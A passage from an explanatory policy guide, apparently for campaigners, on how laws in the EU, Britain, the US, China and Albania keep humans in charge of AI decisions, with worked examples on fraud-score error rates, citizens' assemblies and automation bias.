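Most of these bans forbid a practice no matter who is in charge, so they don't reserve a decision for people. An employer can't make emotion recognition lawful by having a manager check the results. The two rules on policing come closer to reserving a decision. The ban on predicting crime doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment of somebody's involvement in a crime, as long as that assessment already rests on verifiable facts.

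Police in a member state may use live facial recognition only if that state's own law allows it, which leaves the choice to an elected parliament. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may begin without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete all the results if it is refused. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based on the system's output alone.

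### Oversight and explanation

Another part of the act covers "high-risk" systems, which are lawful but must meet extra requirements. They include AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

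Article 14 requires only that a person can step in, not that a person makes each decision, so a bank could comply while its software makes thousands of decisions a day. The main exception is biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law may waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

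The European Union postponed these duties in its 2026 amendments because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates for a campaign are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties for high-risk uses that the act lists, including credit scoring |
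| 2 August 2028 | The duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws |
| 2 August 2030 | The last date for systems that public authorities already had in use |

The high-risk rules have a large gap for older systems. If a bank starts using a credit-scoring system before December 2027, the rules apply only once somebody significantly changes the system's design. A campaign that tells people "from December 2027, a human must be able to overrule the bank's AI" would therefore be wrong about many banks.

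Article 86 of the act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes with AI help, so it could apply in the many cases where an employee makes the final choice.

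The right's start date is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and the amendments don't list the article among the postponed provisions. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the act's general start date also stayed the same. But the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed to December 2027, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then and the right doesn't yet apply. The exemption for older systems causes the same difficulty. Until a court or regulator settles this, a campaign should describe Article 86 as a future right and use the GDPR's information rights for people who need an answer now.

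### Judges

Under Recital 61 in the preamble to the AI Act, AI can support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital creates no duty by itself, so people who quote this one as a ban on robot judges are overstating it. The binding part of the act classes AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk, so the oversight duty will cover it from December 2027. In criminal cases, a separate EU directive on police and justice data bars harmful decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law allows them with safeguards.

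China's Supreme People's Court stated in a December 2022 opinion that AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only for reference, and they remain responsible for their judgments. The parties may also decline AI assistance or stop using it. But the opinion is a policy document for the courts, not a statute, and it gives a defendant no obvious remedy if a judge simply follows the AI's output.

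The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose method the company kept secret. The court upheld his sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn the judge about its weaknesses, including the secrecy of the method.

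The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin courts. The ruling's main weakness is that a judge can be swayed by the score and then list other reasons that would have justified the same sentence, and nobody reading the judgment could tell that the score had mattered.

### Doctors and therapists

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, limits how health insurers use AI to review requests for treatment. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers may still use AI to sort requests and gather evidence.

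The law doesn't protect everyone. Many large American employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves instead of buying insurance, and federal law largely exempts such plans from state insurance rules. Two patients in the same California hospital, with the same illness and the same denial of coverage, may therefore have different rights.

Illinois passed a broader restriction, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. It may draft treatment plans only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public, and each violation of the act can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

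Under this law, a person must conduct the conversations in therapy as well as make the decisions. The law doesn't cover self-help material that makes no claim to be therapy. Someone in Illinois can still tell a general chatbot about their depression, and the law offers little guidance on when that becomes a service that a company may not provide. The law may also leave people who can't afford a therapist, or have to wait months for one, with no help at all rather than help from a machine.

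### War

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act settles who may decide to kill in war. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A campaign that lists the Act among the protections against dangerous AI should mention this exclusion, since many readers will think of weapons first.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement is important because it came from two rival nuclear powers, but it isn't a treaty and has no inspections or penalties. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it would still allow a situation in which a president had minutes to respond to a false alarm from an AI warning system.

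There is less agreement on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement by consensus, so a single country can block the result. The group was to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its draft text referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that could mean a soldier approving every target or a commander setting limits in advance.

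Outside those talks, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for a non-binding resolution that set up further consultations. As of early December 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, although the ordinary laws of war apply to the people who use them. An organiser would therefore be wrong to tell the public that international law already requires a human to approve each attack.

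### The rules on the four-level scale

The table sets each rule against the levels of human control. The third column gives the most automated arrangement that the rule allows.

| Rule | Decision | Most automated level allowed | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A person decides with AI help; under an exception, AI decides and a person may step in | Binding in the EU |
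| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same kinds of decision | AI decides and a person may step in | Binding in Britain |
| AI Act, live facial recognition | Police action against a person the system identifies | A person decides with AI help | Binding where national law allows the practice at all |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk uses such as credit scoring | AI decides and a person may step in | Not before December 2027 |
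| AI Act, recital 61 | Final decisions of courts | A person decides with AI help | Not binding by itself |
| Chinese court opinion of 2022 | Judgments | A person decides with AI help | Policy for Chinese courts |
| *State v. Loomis* | Prison sentences | A person decides with AI help | Binding in Wisconsin |
| SB 1120 | Refusals of care as medically unnecessary | A person decides with AI help | Binding on the insurers that California regulates |
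| Illinois therapy act | Therapeutic conversations and treatment plans | A person alone for conversations; a person with AI help for plans | Binding in Illinois |
| Biden–Xi statement | The use of nuclear weapons | A person decides with AI help | Political statement |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Attacks on individual targets | None agreed | No specific treaty in force |

Only the Illinois rule on conversations keeps AI out entirely. Under the other rules, the person who must decide may look at the software's advice first. A campaign could therefore use "No AI in the courtroom" to demand a new law, but it would misinform people if it used the slogan to describe existing law. In Wisconsin, it could accurately say "A judge must decide your sentence, but may look at a computer's risk score," though that is less stirring.

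People who would hand more decisions to machines can also find support in the table. The two broadest binding rules, in the EU and Britain, both let software make serious decisions under certain conditions. Both require that the person affected can reach somebody with the power to change the result, even when the software is at least as accurate and fast as a human.

### What to demand when a bank refuses a loan

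Suppose that the benefit claimant, who lives in an EU country, finds a job and applies online for a €3,000 loan to pay off her rent arrears. The bank's website obtains a score from a credit agency and refuses her within ten seconds, so presumably nobody read her application.

The bank will probably rely on the contract exception in Article 22 and argue that it needs automation to handle applications. She can dispute this, because a person could have assessed her application instead. Even if the bank is right, she keeps the safeguards that come with the exception.

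| She asks for | Can she insist on it? |
|---|---|
| Confirmation that software made the decision | Yes |
| An explanation she can understand of how her data led to the refusal | Yes, from the bank, and from the agency too if the bank draws strongly on its score |
| Correction of wrong information, such as a debt she has already paid | Yes, from whoever holds it |
| A person who reconsiders the refusal and reads her evidence | Yes |
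| The complete formula and every weight in it | Usually not, though a regulator or court can examine them |
| A person who decides from the start, without software | Only if the bank can't rely on an exception |
| The loan | No |

She may have a stronger right under the EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers any assessment that involves automated processing, so it still applies if a bank employee approves the score. She can ask for an explanation, give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Her exact rights depend on the national law that puts the directive into effect, which an organiser should check for delays and differences.

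A campaign could print a short request for people to copy: "Did software make this decision? Which information about me counted against me, and where did you get it? I would like a person who can change the decision to look at it again, with the enclosed documents." The documents matter most because a new employment contract or a receipt for a paid debt gives the reviewer a reason to reach a different result, while a general complaint about algorithms does not.

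The reviewer may still refuse her, perhaps for the same reason as the software. A low income is a legitimate ground for refusing a loan. If the bank doesn't answer or gives her an empty explanation, she can complain to the data protection authority and then go to court. This can take years. OQ complained to the authority in October 2018, and the EU's court ruled in December 2023, but the case still had to return to Germany.

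In Britain she could ask for much the same things after the refusal, but the bank wouldn't need one of the three exceptions to let software refuse her. In the United States, federal credit law would entitle her to the specific main reasons for the refusal, but not to have a person reconsider it.

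## Questions for elected bodies and how the public can help settle them

A claimant who appeals against a suspended payment may get her rent money back, but the system that flagged her will keep flagging honest people at the same rate. Changing that rate is a political decision that the people who hear appeals have no authority to make.

### What makes a decision political

Officials apply rules that other people have made. A caseworker, for example, has to find out whether a claimant declared her wages and whether the law entitles her to help. This can be difficult, and two caseworkers may disagree, but parliament has already decided what they should look for, and a tribunal can correct their mistakes.

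Parliament, or a council with the necessary powers, has to decide what the office should look for. If the office wants to use an AI system, the elected body also has to decide whether to allow it, for what aim, and how many errors of one kind to accept to avoid errors of another. The aim is easy to overlook. An office could search its records for fraudsters or for people who qualify for help but have never claimed it. If it buys only the fraud software, it has chosen between these aims, possibly without anybody noticing.

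| Question | Who should settle it | What a citizen can do about a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should the office score claimants at all? | Parliament or the council | Vote, campaign or petition |
| Should it look for fraud, for unclaimed benefits or for both? | Parliament or the council | Vote, campaign or petition |
| How many honest people may it flag for each fraudster it catches? | Parliament or the council, perhaps by setting a limit | Vote, campaign or petition, if the office publishes the figures |
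| Did this claimant hide her wages? | A caseworker | Ask for human review, then appeal |

Scholars have long disagreed about how clean this division is. Woodrow Wilson, then a political scientist and later US president, wrote in 1887 that administrative questions are not political ones. Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) placed the division inside each decision, which combines beliefs about facts with value judgements. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, teachers and welfare workers have so much discretion that their routines become the policy in practice. On this view, a caseworker who ignores small discrepancies because she has forty files on her desk is setting an error rate that no elected body approved.

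Software turns much of that discretion into a setting, which the supplier may have chosen before delivery. This has a democratic advantage, because a council can read a setting, debate it and change it within a day, which it can hardly do with the habits of a hundred caseworkers. The advantage disappears if everyone treats the setting as a technical detail and no councillor sees it.

### Thirteen honest people for each extra fraudster

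Suppose a benefits office has 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are fraudsters, and can run its fraud-scoring system on a loose or a strict setting.

| Result | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters caught, out of 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
| Honest claimants flagged, out of 99,000 | 4,950 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 38% |
| Share of all claimants the system classifies correctly | 95.0% | 98.6% |

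The loose setting catches 300 more fraudsters and flags 3,960 more honest people:

3,960 ÷ 300 = 13.2,

or about 13 additional false positives for each additional fraudster.

The last row of the table is not enough reason to choose the strict setting. A system that never flagged anybody would classify 99% of claimants correctly, because 99% are honest, but it would catch no fraud. Counting correct classifications treats a missed fraudster and a wrongly flagged family as equally bad, which is a value judgement few people would make if asked.

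Putting a price on the errors helps a little. If each fraudster costs the office €5,000 a year, the loose setting saves an extra €1.5 million, or about €379 for each of the 3,960 additional false positives. Ignoring the staff time needed to check the flags, the loose setting is worthwhile by this measure if the average false positive does less than €379 of harm. The harm ranges from much less than that, for a claimant who has to send in one more payslip, to far more, for a family that loses its home. Even if people agreed on the average harm, the savings would go to taxpayers in general while the harm would fall on the people the system flagged, and comparing totals can't show whether that is fair.

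An elected body could also allow the loose setting but require a caseworker to read the file before the office suspends any payment. At half an hour per file, reviewing the 5,850 flags would take 2,925 hours, or a little under two full-time jobs, compared with about half a job on the strict setting. Some voters would think the extra salaries worth paying to catch 300 more fraudsters without stopping anybody's rent by mistake. Others would rather spend the money on something else, or object to the office scoring people at all.

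Legislatures can't vote on every setting in every system. They have the same problem with interest rates, so in Britain the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the rate. A parliament could likewise limit how many honest people the office may flag for each fraudster it catches, require the office to publish the results every year, and leave the adjustments to specialists.

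A more serious worry is that voters may not mind errors that happen to other people. Benefit claimants are a minority, and often an unpopular one. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the tax authorities of a country with free elections wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Political control therefore works best alongside rights that a majority can't easily remove, such as the right to a hearing.

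### What people say they want

Americans distinguish sharply between uses of AI. In the 2025 survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 74% accepted at least a small role for AI in forecasting the weather, and 70% accepted one in searching for fraud in benefit claims. Only 27% accepted any role in decisions about how to govern the country, while 60% wanted AI to have none. On choosing jurors, 33% were for a role and 47% were against. Fifty-seven percent said they had little or no control over whether they encounter AI in their own lives, and 61% wanted more control over how it is used.

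The Swiss surveys by Baumann and colleagues asked how much control people should keep over seven kinds of decision, including loans, medical diagnosis, job interviews and the release of prisoners. The averages across all seven were:

| Best way to decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides alone | 18% | 26% |
| A person decides with AI help | 42% | 41% |
| AI decides, and a person always checks | 30% | 26% |
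| AI decides alone | 8% | 7% |

The rise in the top row is the largest change, and the small fall in the bottom row could be due to chance. But two thirds of the answers in 2023 still favoured some combination of people and AI, so it would be a misuse of this survey to cite it in a campaign for keeping AI out of decisions. The averages also hide large differences between decisions. About 40% wanted a person to decide alone on releasing prisoners, stopping a patient's therapy and other matters with serious consequences.

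A newer survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covers military uses of AI. In January 2026, the polling firm Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated three lethal and three non-lethal uses with different degrees of automation. Support fell as automation increased and was lower for lethal uses. In every country, the least popular use was a system that applies lethal force without any human involvement.

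### People who would prefer AI to politicians

Other polls seem to show a public quite willing to give AI political power. IE University, a private university in Spain, reported in 2019 that a quarter of Europeans would let AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI system with access to citizens' data. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour, with support highest in Spain, at 66%, while 69% of the British were against.

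These results conflict with the American ones less than they seem to. People answering the IE question could choose to get rid of some politicians, so their answers reflected their opinion of politicians as well as of AI. Somebody who thinks members of parliament are corrupt might prefer almost any replacement. Few people had a real system in mind either, since no system in 2021 could plausibly have done the job.

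Still, the people who say yes have reasons that deserve an answer. A machine doesn't need campaign donations, doesn't give jobs to relatives, and could in principle read every submission to a public consultation. But somebody has to give it an aim. An AI member of parliament that serves "the public interest" would need instructions on how to weigh a commuter's interest in a new road against that of the people living beside it. Writing those instructions is the political decision that voters thought they had taken away from politicians. Voters also couldn't remove whoever writes them unless that post were elected.

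Voters have had at least one chance to choose something similar. In the 2024 British general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to follow policies that an AI system had worked out with local residents. He received 179 votes. One eccentric candidacy proves little, but people may tell a pollster they like an idea without being willing to vote for it.

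### Why polls can't draw the line

The 70% of Americans who accept using AI to look for benefit fraud haven't said which setting they want. Pew didn't mention honest claimants in its question, and a respondent who would support catching 600 cases of fraud with 990 false positives might reject catching 900 with 4,950. A campaign could include those numbers in a better question, but most respondents would still answer it in under a minute, without hearing from a fraud investigator or anyone whose help with rent had stopped.

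Jungherr and colleagues found signs that people don't answer such questions separately. The strongest predictor of support for military AI was whether respondents thought AI in general was beneficial, ahead of their views on the use of military force. Opposition in principle to machines that kill mattered mainly for fully autonomous weapons. People who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country would need it. The researchers suggest that most people know little about military systems and rely on mental shortcuts, so good experiences with a chatbot might influence their views on drones.

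Definitions also have a large effect on survey answers. The Swiss respondents first read an explanation of AI that listed voice assistants, self-driving cars and facial recognition, with an instruction to disregard imaginary systems more intelligent than people. That was a sensible way to get comparable answers in 2022, but someone who has since read about AI proving famous theorems would probably have a different technology in mind.

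Public opinion can also change faster than law. The share of Swiss survey answers in favour of human-only decisions grew by almost half in 17 months. A statute based on the 2022 result would already have been out of step with public opinion when the second survey came out, but revising it after every survey would leave offices unable to plan. People with university degrees remained about as accepting of AI as before, while those with less education became more critical of it, so an average of the two groups would describe neither well.

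Polls are still useful for finding out where the public disagrees and which uses of AI it finds intolerable. An elected body that wanted to let AI release prisoners would learn from them that it needed to justify the plan thoroughly to the public.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly gives a small group of residents the time and information that poll respondents lack. In 2019, two citizens' juries, which are smaller assemblies, discussed AI in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members and met for five days. In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, it brought together 60 people for three weekends to discuss AI.

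**Selection** normally takes two draws. The organisers write to several thousand addresses picked at random, and most people don't reply. If 12,000 letters bring in 480 volunteers, a second draw picks perhaps 60 of them so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and place of residence. People with strong opinions are more likely to volunteer, so an assembly on AI should also match the range of views on the subject. Kennedy and colleagues found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 10% were more excited and 38% felt both equally. An American assembly of 60 would therefore need about 30 members who are mainly worried, 6 who are mainly enthusiastic, 23 who feel both equally and one with no opinion. Payment and childcare also matter, because without them the people most likely to be claiming benefits are among the least able to come.

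An organiser can most easily steer the result through the **evidence**, sometimes without intending to. For a decision on the fraud score, members should hear from a fraud investigator, a claimant the system wrongly flagged, the supplier and someone who can explain the table of errors. People on opposite sides should check the briefing material in advance, and members should be able to call their own witnesses.

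The English juries had an unusually well-designed question because jurors couldn't ask for both perfect accuracy and a full explanation. They compared three AI systems, and the more accurate a system was, the less it could explain its results. Jurors had to choose one system for each of four tasks: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution.

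**Discussion** usually alternates between small tables, each with a trained facilitator, and sessions with all members. The facilitator's main job is to stop confident talkers from dominating. Members are free to change their minds, and organisers should survey them at the start and end to see whether they did.

Recommendations should state how many members supported each one and why the others didn't. In their 2021 report on the English juries, van der Veer and colleagues found that jurors preferred accuracy to explanation in the two medical cases. A patient with a suspected stroke mainly needs the right diagnosis. In the other two cases, jurors valued explanation at least as much as accuracy, partly because rejected applicants can learn from the reasons and partly because reasons make bias easier to discover. These findings are useful because professionals often assume that people want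 explanations everywhere.

The size of the vote deserves some caution. Suppose an assembly of 60 votes 33 to 27 for the strict setting, or 55%. Even if it were a perfect random sample, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.126,

or nearly 13 percentage points either way. The vote wouldn't show that most of the public would reach the same view after hearing the same evidence. The assembly's reasons are generally worth more than a narrow majority.

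The official response often decides whether the effort was worthwhile. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, helped set up the English juries. In May 2020 it and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, published guidance advising organisations to adapt their explanations to the setting and the decision. The juries' findings are recognisable in that advice, but it doesn't force a hospital or an employer to use any particular system.

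The Belgian panel's report was meant to inform the EU's priorities for the next five years. But negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, about two months before the panel first met, so the panel had no influence on the most important European law on its subject.

An organiser can avoid that by finding out when the elected body will decide and planning backwards from that date. It also helps to get a written promise before the first meeting that states who will respond and by when, and commits them to giving a reason for each recommendation they reject. For the fraud score, an assembly might recommend that the office flag no more than three honest claimants per fraudster caught. The strict setting (about 1.7) would meet that limit, but the loose one (5.5) would not. The council could then accept the limit or explain publicly why it wants a different one.

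Critics of assemblies object that nobody elected the members and nobody can remove them. This is a good reason to let an assembly advise but leave the decision with the elected body. Critics also point out that a government can choose the question, delay the answer and use the assembly for show. This has happened, so a campaign that recruits people for an assembly should tell them plainly how much influence they will have. People who don't want to wait for an assembly can ask their representative how many honest people the local system flags, who approved the setting and when the council last discussed it.

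### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a new member of his cabinet. Diella had previously helped people find services on the government's website. Rama said it would make the bidding for government contracts "100% incorruptible".

A week later, screens in parliament showed a speech by Diella that included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", according to the German broadcaster DW. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that the government's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament while the opposition boycotted the vote.

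Rama's proposal addresses a real problem. Officials who award contracts can take bribes, and one common trick is to write the technical requirements so that only a friend's company can meet them. Software that checks every tender against thousands of earlier ones might well detect this. But Rama's own figures also show what people can do without AI. He said in November 2026 that the share of procedures awarded by direct negotiation, without a competition, had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025. Nearly all of that improvement must have come before Diella took office.

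The evidence suggests that Diella, Albania's virtual minister, has a much more modest role than its title implies. The title "minister" implies that AI decides alone, at the far end of the four-level scale. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described Diella as still technically a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. A year after the appointment, the economy minister was aiming to introduce AI into public procurement by autumn 2027, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government notice from the Media and Information Agency.

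Later plans are more detailed. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* records that Rama presented a new procurement system in which Diella would collect each company's documents from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of requirements and the evaluation of bids. AI would support every step, but people would make the decisions. If the government keeps to this, the minister will in practice be office software, and Albania will be like many other countries where a person decides with AI help.

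In a separate dispute, the actor Anila Bisha sued for €1 million over the use of her face. She says she agreed to lend her image and voice to the website assistant for one year and learned of its promotion from television. The government says her claim has no basis.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged Diella's appointment in Albania's Constitutional Court, arguing that the president's decrees had created a ministry and powers without any basis in the constitution. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request, so the decrees stand. But Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court also ruled out any use of AI to create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability.

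The court's full reasons appeared a month later. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges regarded Diella as a tool for processing procurement data. It isn't a person, can't act independently in law and has no ministry, so the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the decrees as unconstitutional.

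Either side could call this a victory, since the government kept its minister and the opposition obtained a ruling that the minister has no power. A person therefore remains answerable for every Albanian tender, and a citizen who suspects corruption should ask for that person's name.

They should also ask who controls the software. In December 2025, an Albanian court placed senior officials of the agency that runs Diella under house arrest or other restrictions during an investigation into alleged corruption in the agency's tenders. Investigators have not shown that anybody tampered with Diella, and the officials may be innocent. But a system is no harder to corrupt than the people who choose its data and settings, and whoever controls a system that assesses every tender in the country could sell influence over more contracts than any single official could before.

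### Who sets the pace of the most advanced AI

How fast companies should develop more powerful AI is also a political question, on a far larger scale than a fraud score. Faster development may bring new medicines sooner and keep a country ahead of its rivals, but it leaves less time to find out whether people can control the systems. Some groups would gain and others would lose, and safety tests cannot determine how much risk a society should accept for an earlier cure.

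At present, the companies mostly decide, and AI does a growing part of the work. Faisal reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September 2026 at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. Specialists call the next stage recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement.

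Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to take a larger part in these decisions. In the statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". His proposed Manchester Compact has four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them;
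- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and criminals and other bad actors can't get hold of it.

Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham hopes that its members will sign the compact at a summit that November, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Attackers using AI tools had just demonstrated the dangers by forcing the department that pays British benefits to take some of its services offline.

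The bluntest objection came from President Donald Trump, who wrote in September, two months before Burnham published the plan, that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Both leaders would leave the matter to elected politicians, but they disagree about whether a government should bind itself by agreement with others. A serious argument for Trump's position is that if a rival signs the compact and secretly ignores it, only the honest countries slow down, and that American voters can remove a president but not the G20. But most of the people who would suffer from an American mistake can't vote in American elections.

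Other objections concern the text. The AI Security Institute says nobody yet knows how to guarantee what the first guardrail calls for. Governments could treat it as a condition and refuse to allow more powerful models until developers can meet it, or they could treat it as an aspiration, which might change very little. None of the four guardrails mentions speed, a limit on capabilities or a pause, so the compact would disappoint many who signed petitions against superintelligence. It could also come late, because AI will be far more capable by the summit if it keeps improving at the rate METR has measured.

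Checking compliance would also take staff and money. ABC News puts the budget of the American government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives. The institute has offered to help other countries and plans to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting.

Britain's own policy isn't settled either. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. By 4 December, PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) was treating the subject as party politics. A publicly funded awareness campaign can explain the compact and the objections to it, but should describe the compact as a proposal that no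 country has yet joined and shouldn't ask people to support it.

It could, however, help the public be heard before the summit. The English juries needed a week each and the Belgian panel three weekends, so there is time for a national assembly on the pace of AI if preparations start early in 2027. Its members could consider what evidence of safety a company should produce before training a much more powerful model, how long a delay they would accept to get that evidence, and whether the prime minister should need a vote in parliament before signing.

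## When human review exists only on paper

Most laws that restrict automated decisions rely on a person who either makes the decision or can reverse it. A campaign may therefore correctly tell a benefit claimant that a caseworker decides whether to stop her rent money. She will probably assume that somebody reads her file and would notice a mistake. If the caseworker only clicks "confirm" on a list of names, the message is legally correct but gives her a false sense of safety, and she may not bother to send the payslip that would clear her.

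*The limits of AI*, Bhardwaj's post on a University of Bath blog, warns against taking humans out of the loop. It recommends transparency and strict human oversight for untested AI in policing, health care and social services, and mentions the Dutch benefits scandal as an example of the harm AI can do. But Dutch officials and judges took part in that scandal throughout.

### 144 seconds per file

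Suppose a caseworker has to review 200 files in an eight-hour day. Without any breaks, she has

28,800 seconds ÷ 200 = 144 seconds

for each file. That is long enough to check a name and a date, but probably not to compare a year of payslips with a bank statement. If she spent 15 minutes on each of 20 difficult files, the other 180 would get one minute each. Spending 15 minutes on every file would take 50 hours of work a day, or more than six caseworkers. An office that bought the software to save on staff is unlikely to hire them.

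More time would let a reviewer read the evidence, but it wouldn't guarantee that they disagreed with the software when they should. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes mixed evidence on whether time pressure makes people more likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and give too little weight to evidence against it. A caseworker might suspend an honest claimant's payments because the fraud score is high, or overlook obvious fraud because the system didn't flag it.

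The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Each image had a suggested rating next to it. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
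|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't predict how often doctors make mistakes in practice, because a hospital would presumably not keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. They are also compatible with the Swedish trial in which radiologists found more cancers with AI support. Automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong, so a reviewer who follows a very accurate system may get good results, but she then does little to catch its mistakes.

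The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. An office that asks staff to challenge AI scores may therefore discourage them from doing so if confirming a score takes one click but rejecting it takes a written justification.

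People don't always follow AI advice, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants identified something, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. Automation bias rates were 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

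The setting also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence or none. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A caseworker who knows her subject and has time to read may do well too, but one who has to clear a queue of 200 files is in a position more like the online workers'.

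### Checks that people cannot carry out

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict only decisions that software makes alone, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having a person sign off. Others require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, usually without defining it.

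Green argues that people can't reliably do the checking that any of these policies expect. They accept some bad advice and override some good advice, and generally can't tell which is which. Checking is also harder than their previous task, because an agency often buys a system that predicts better than its staff for that very reason, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

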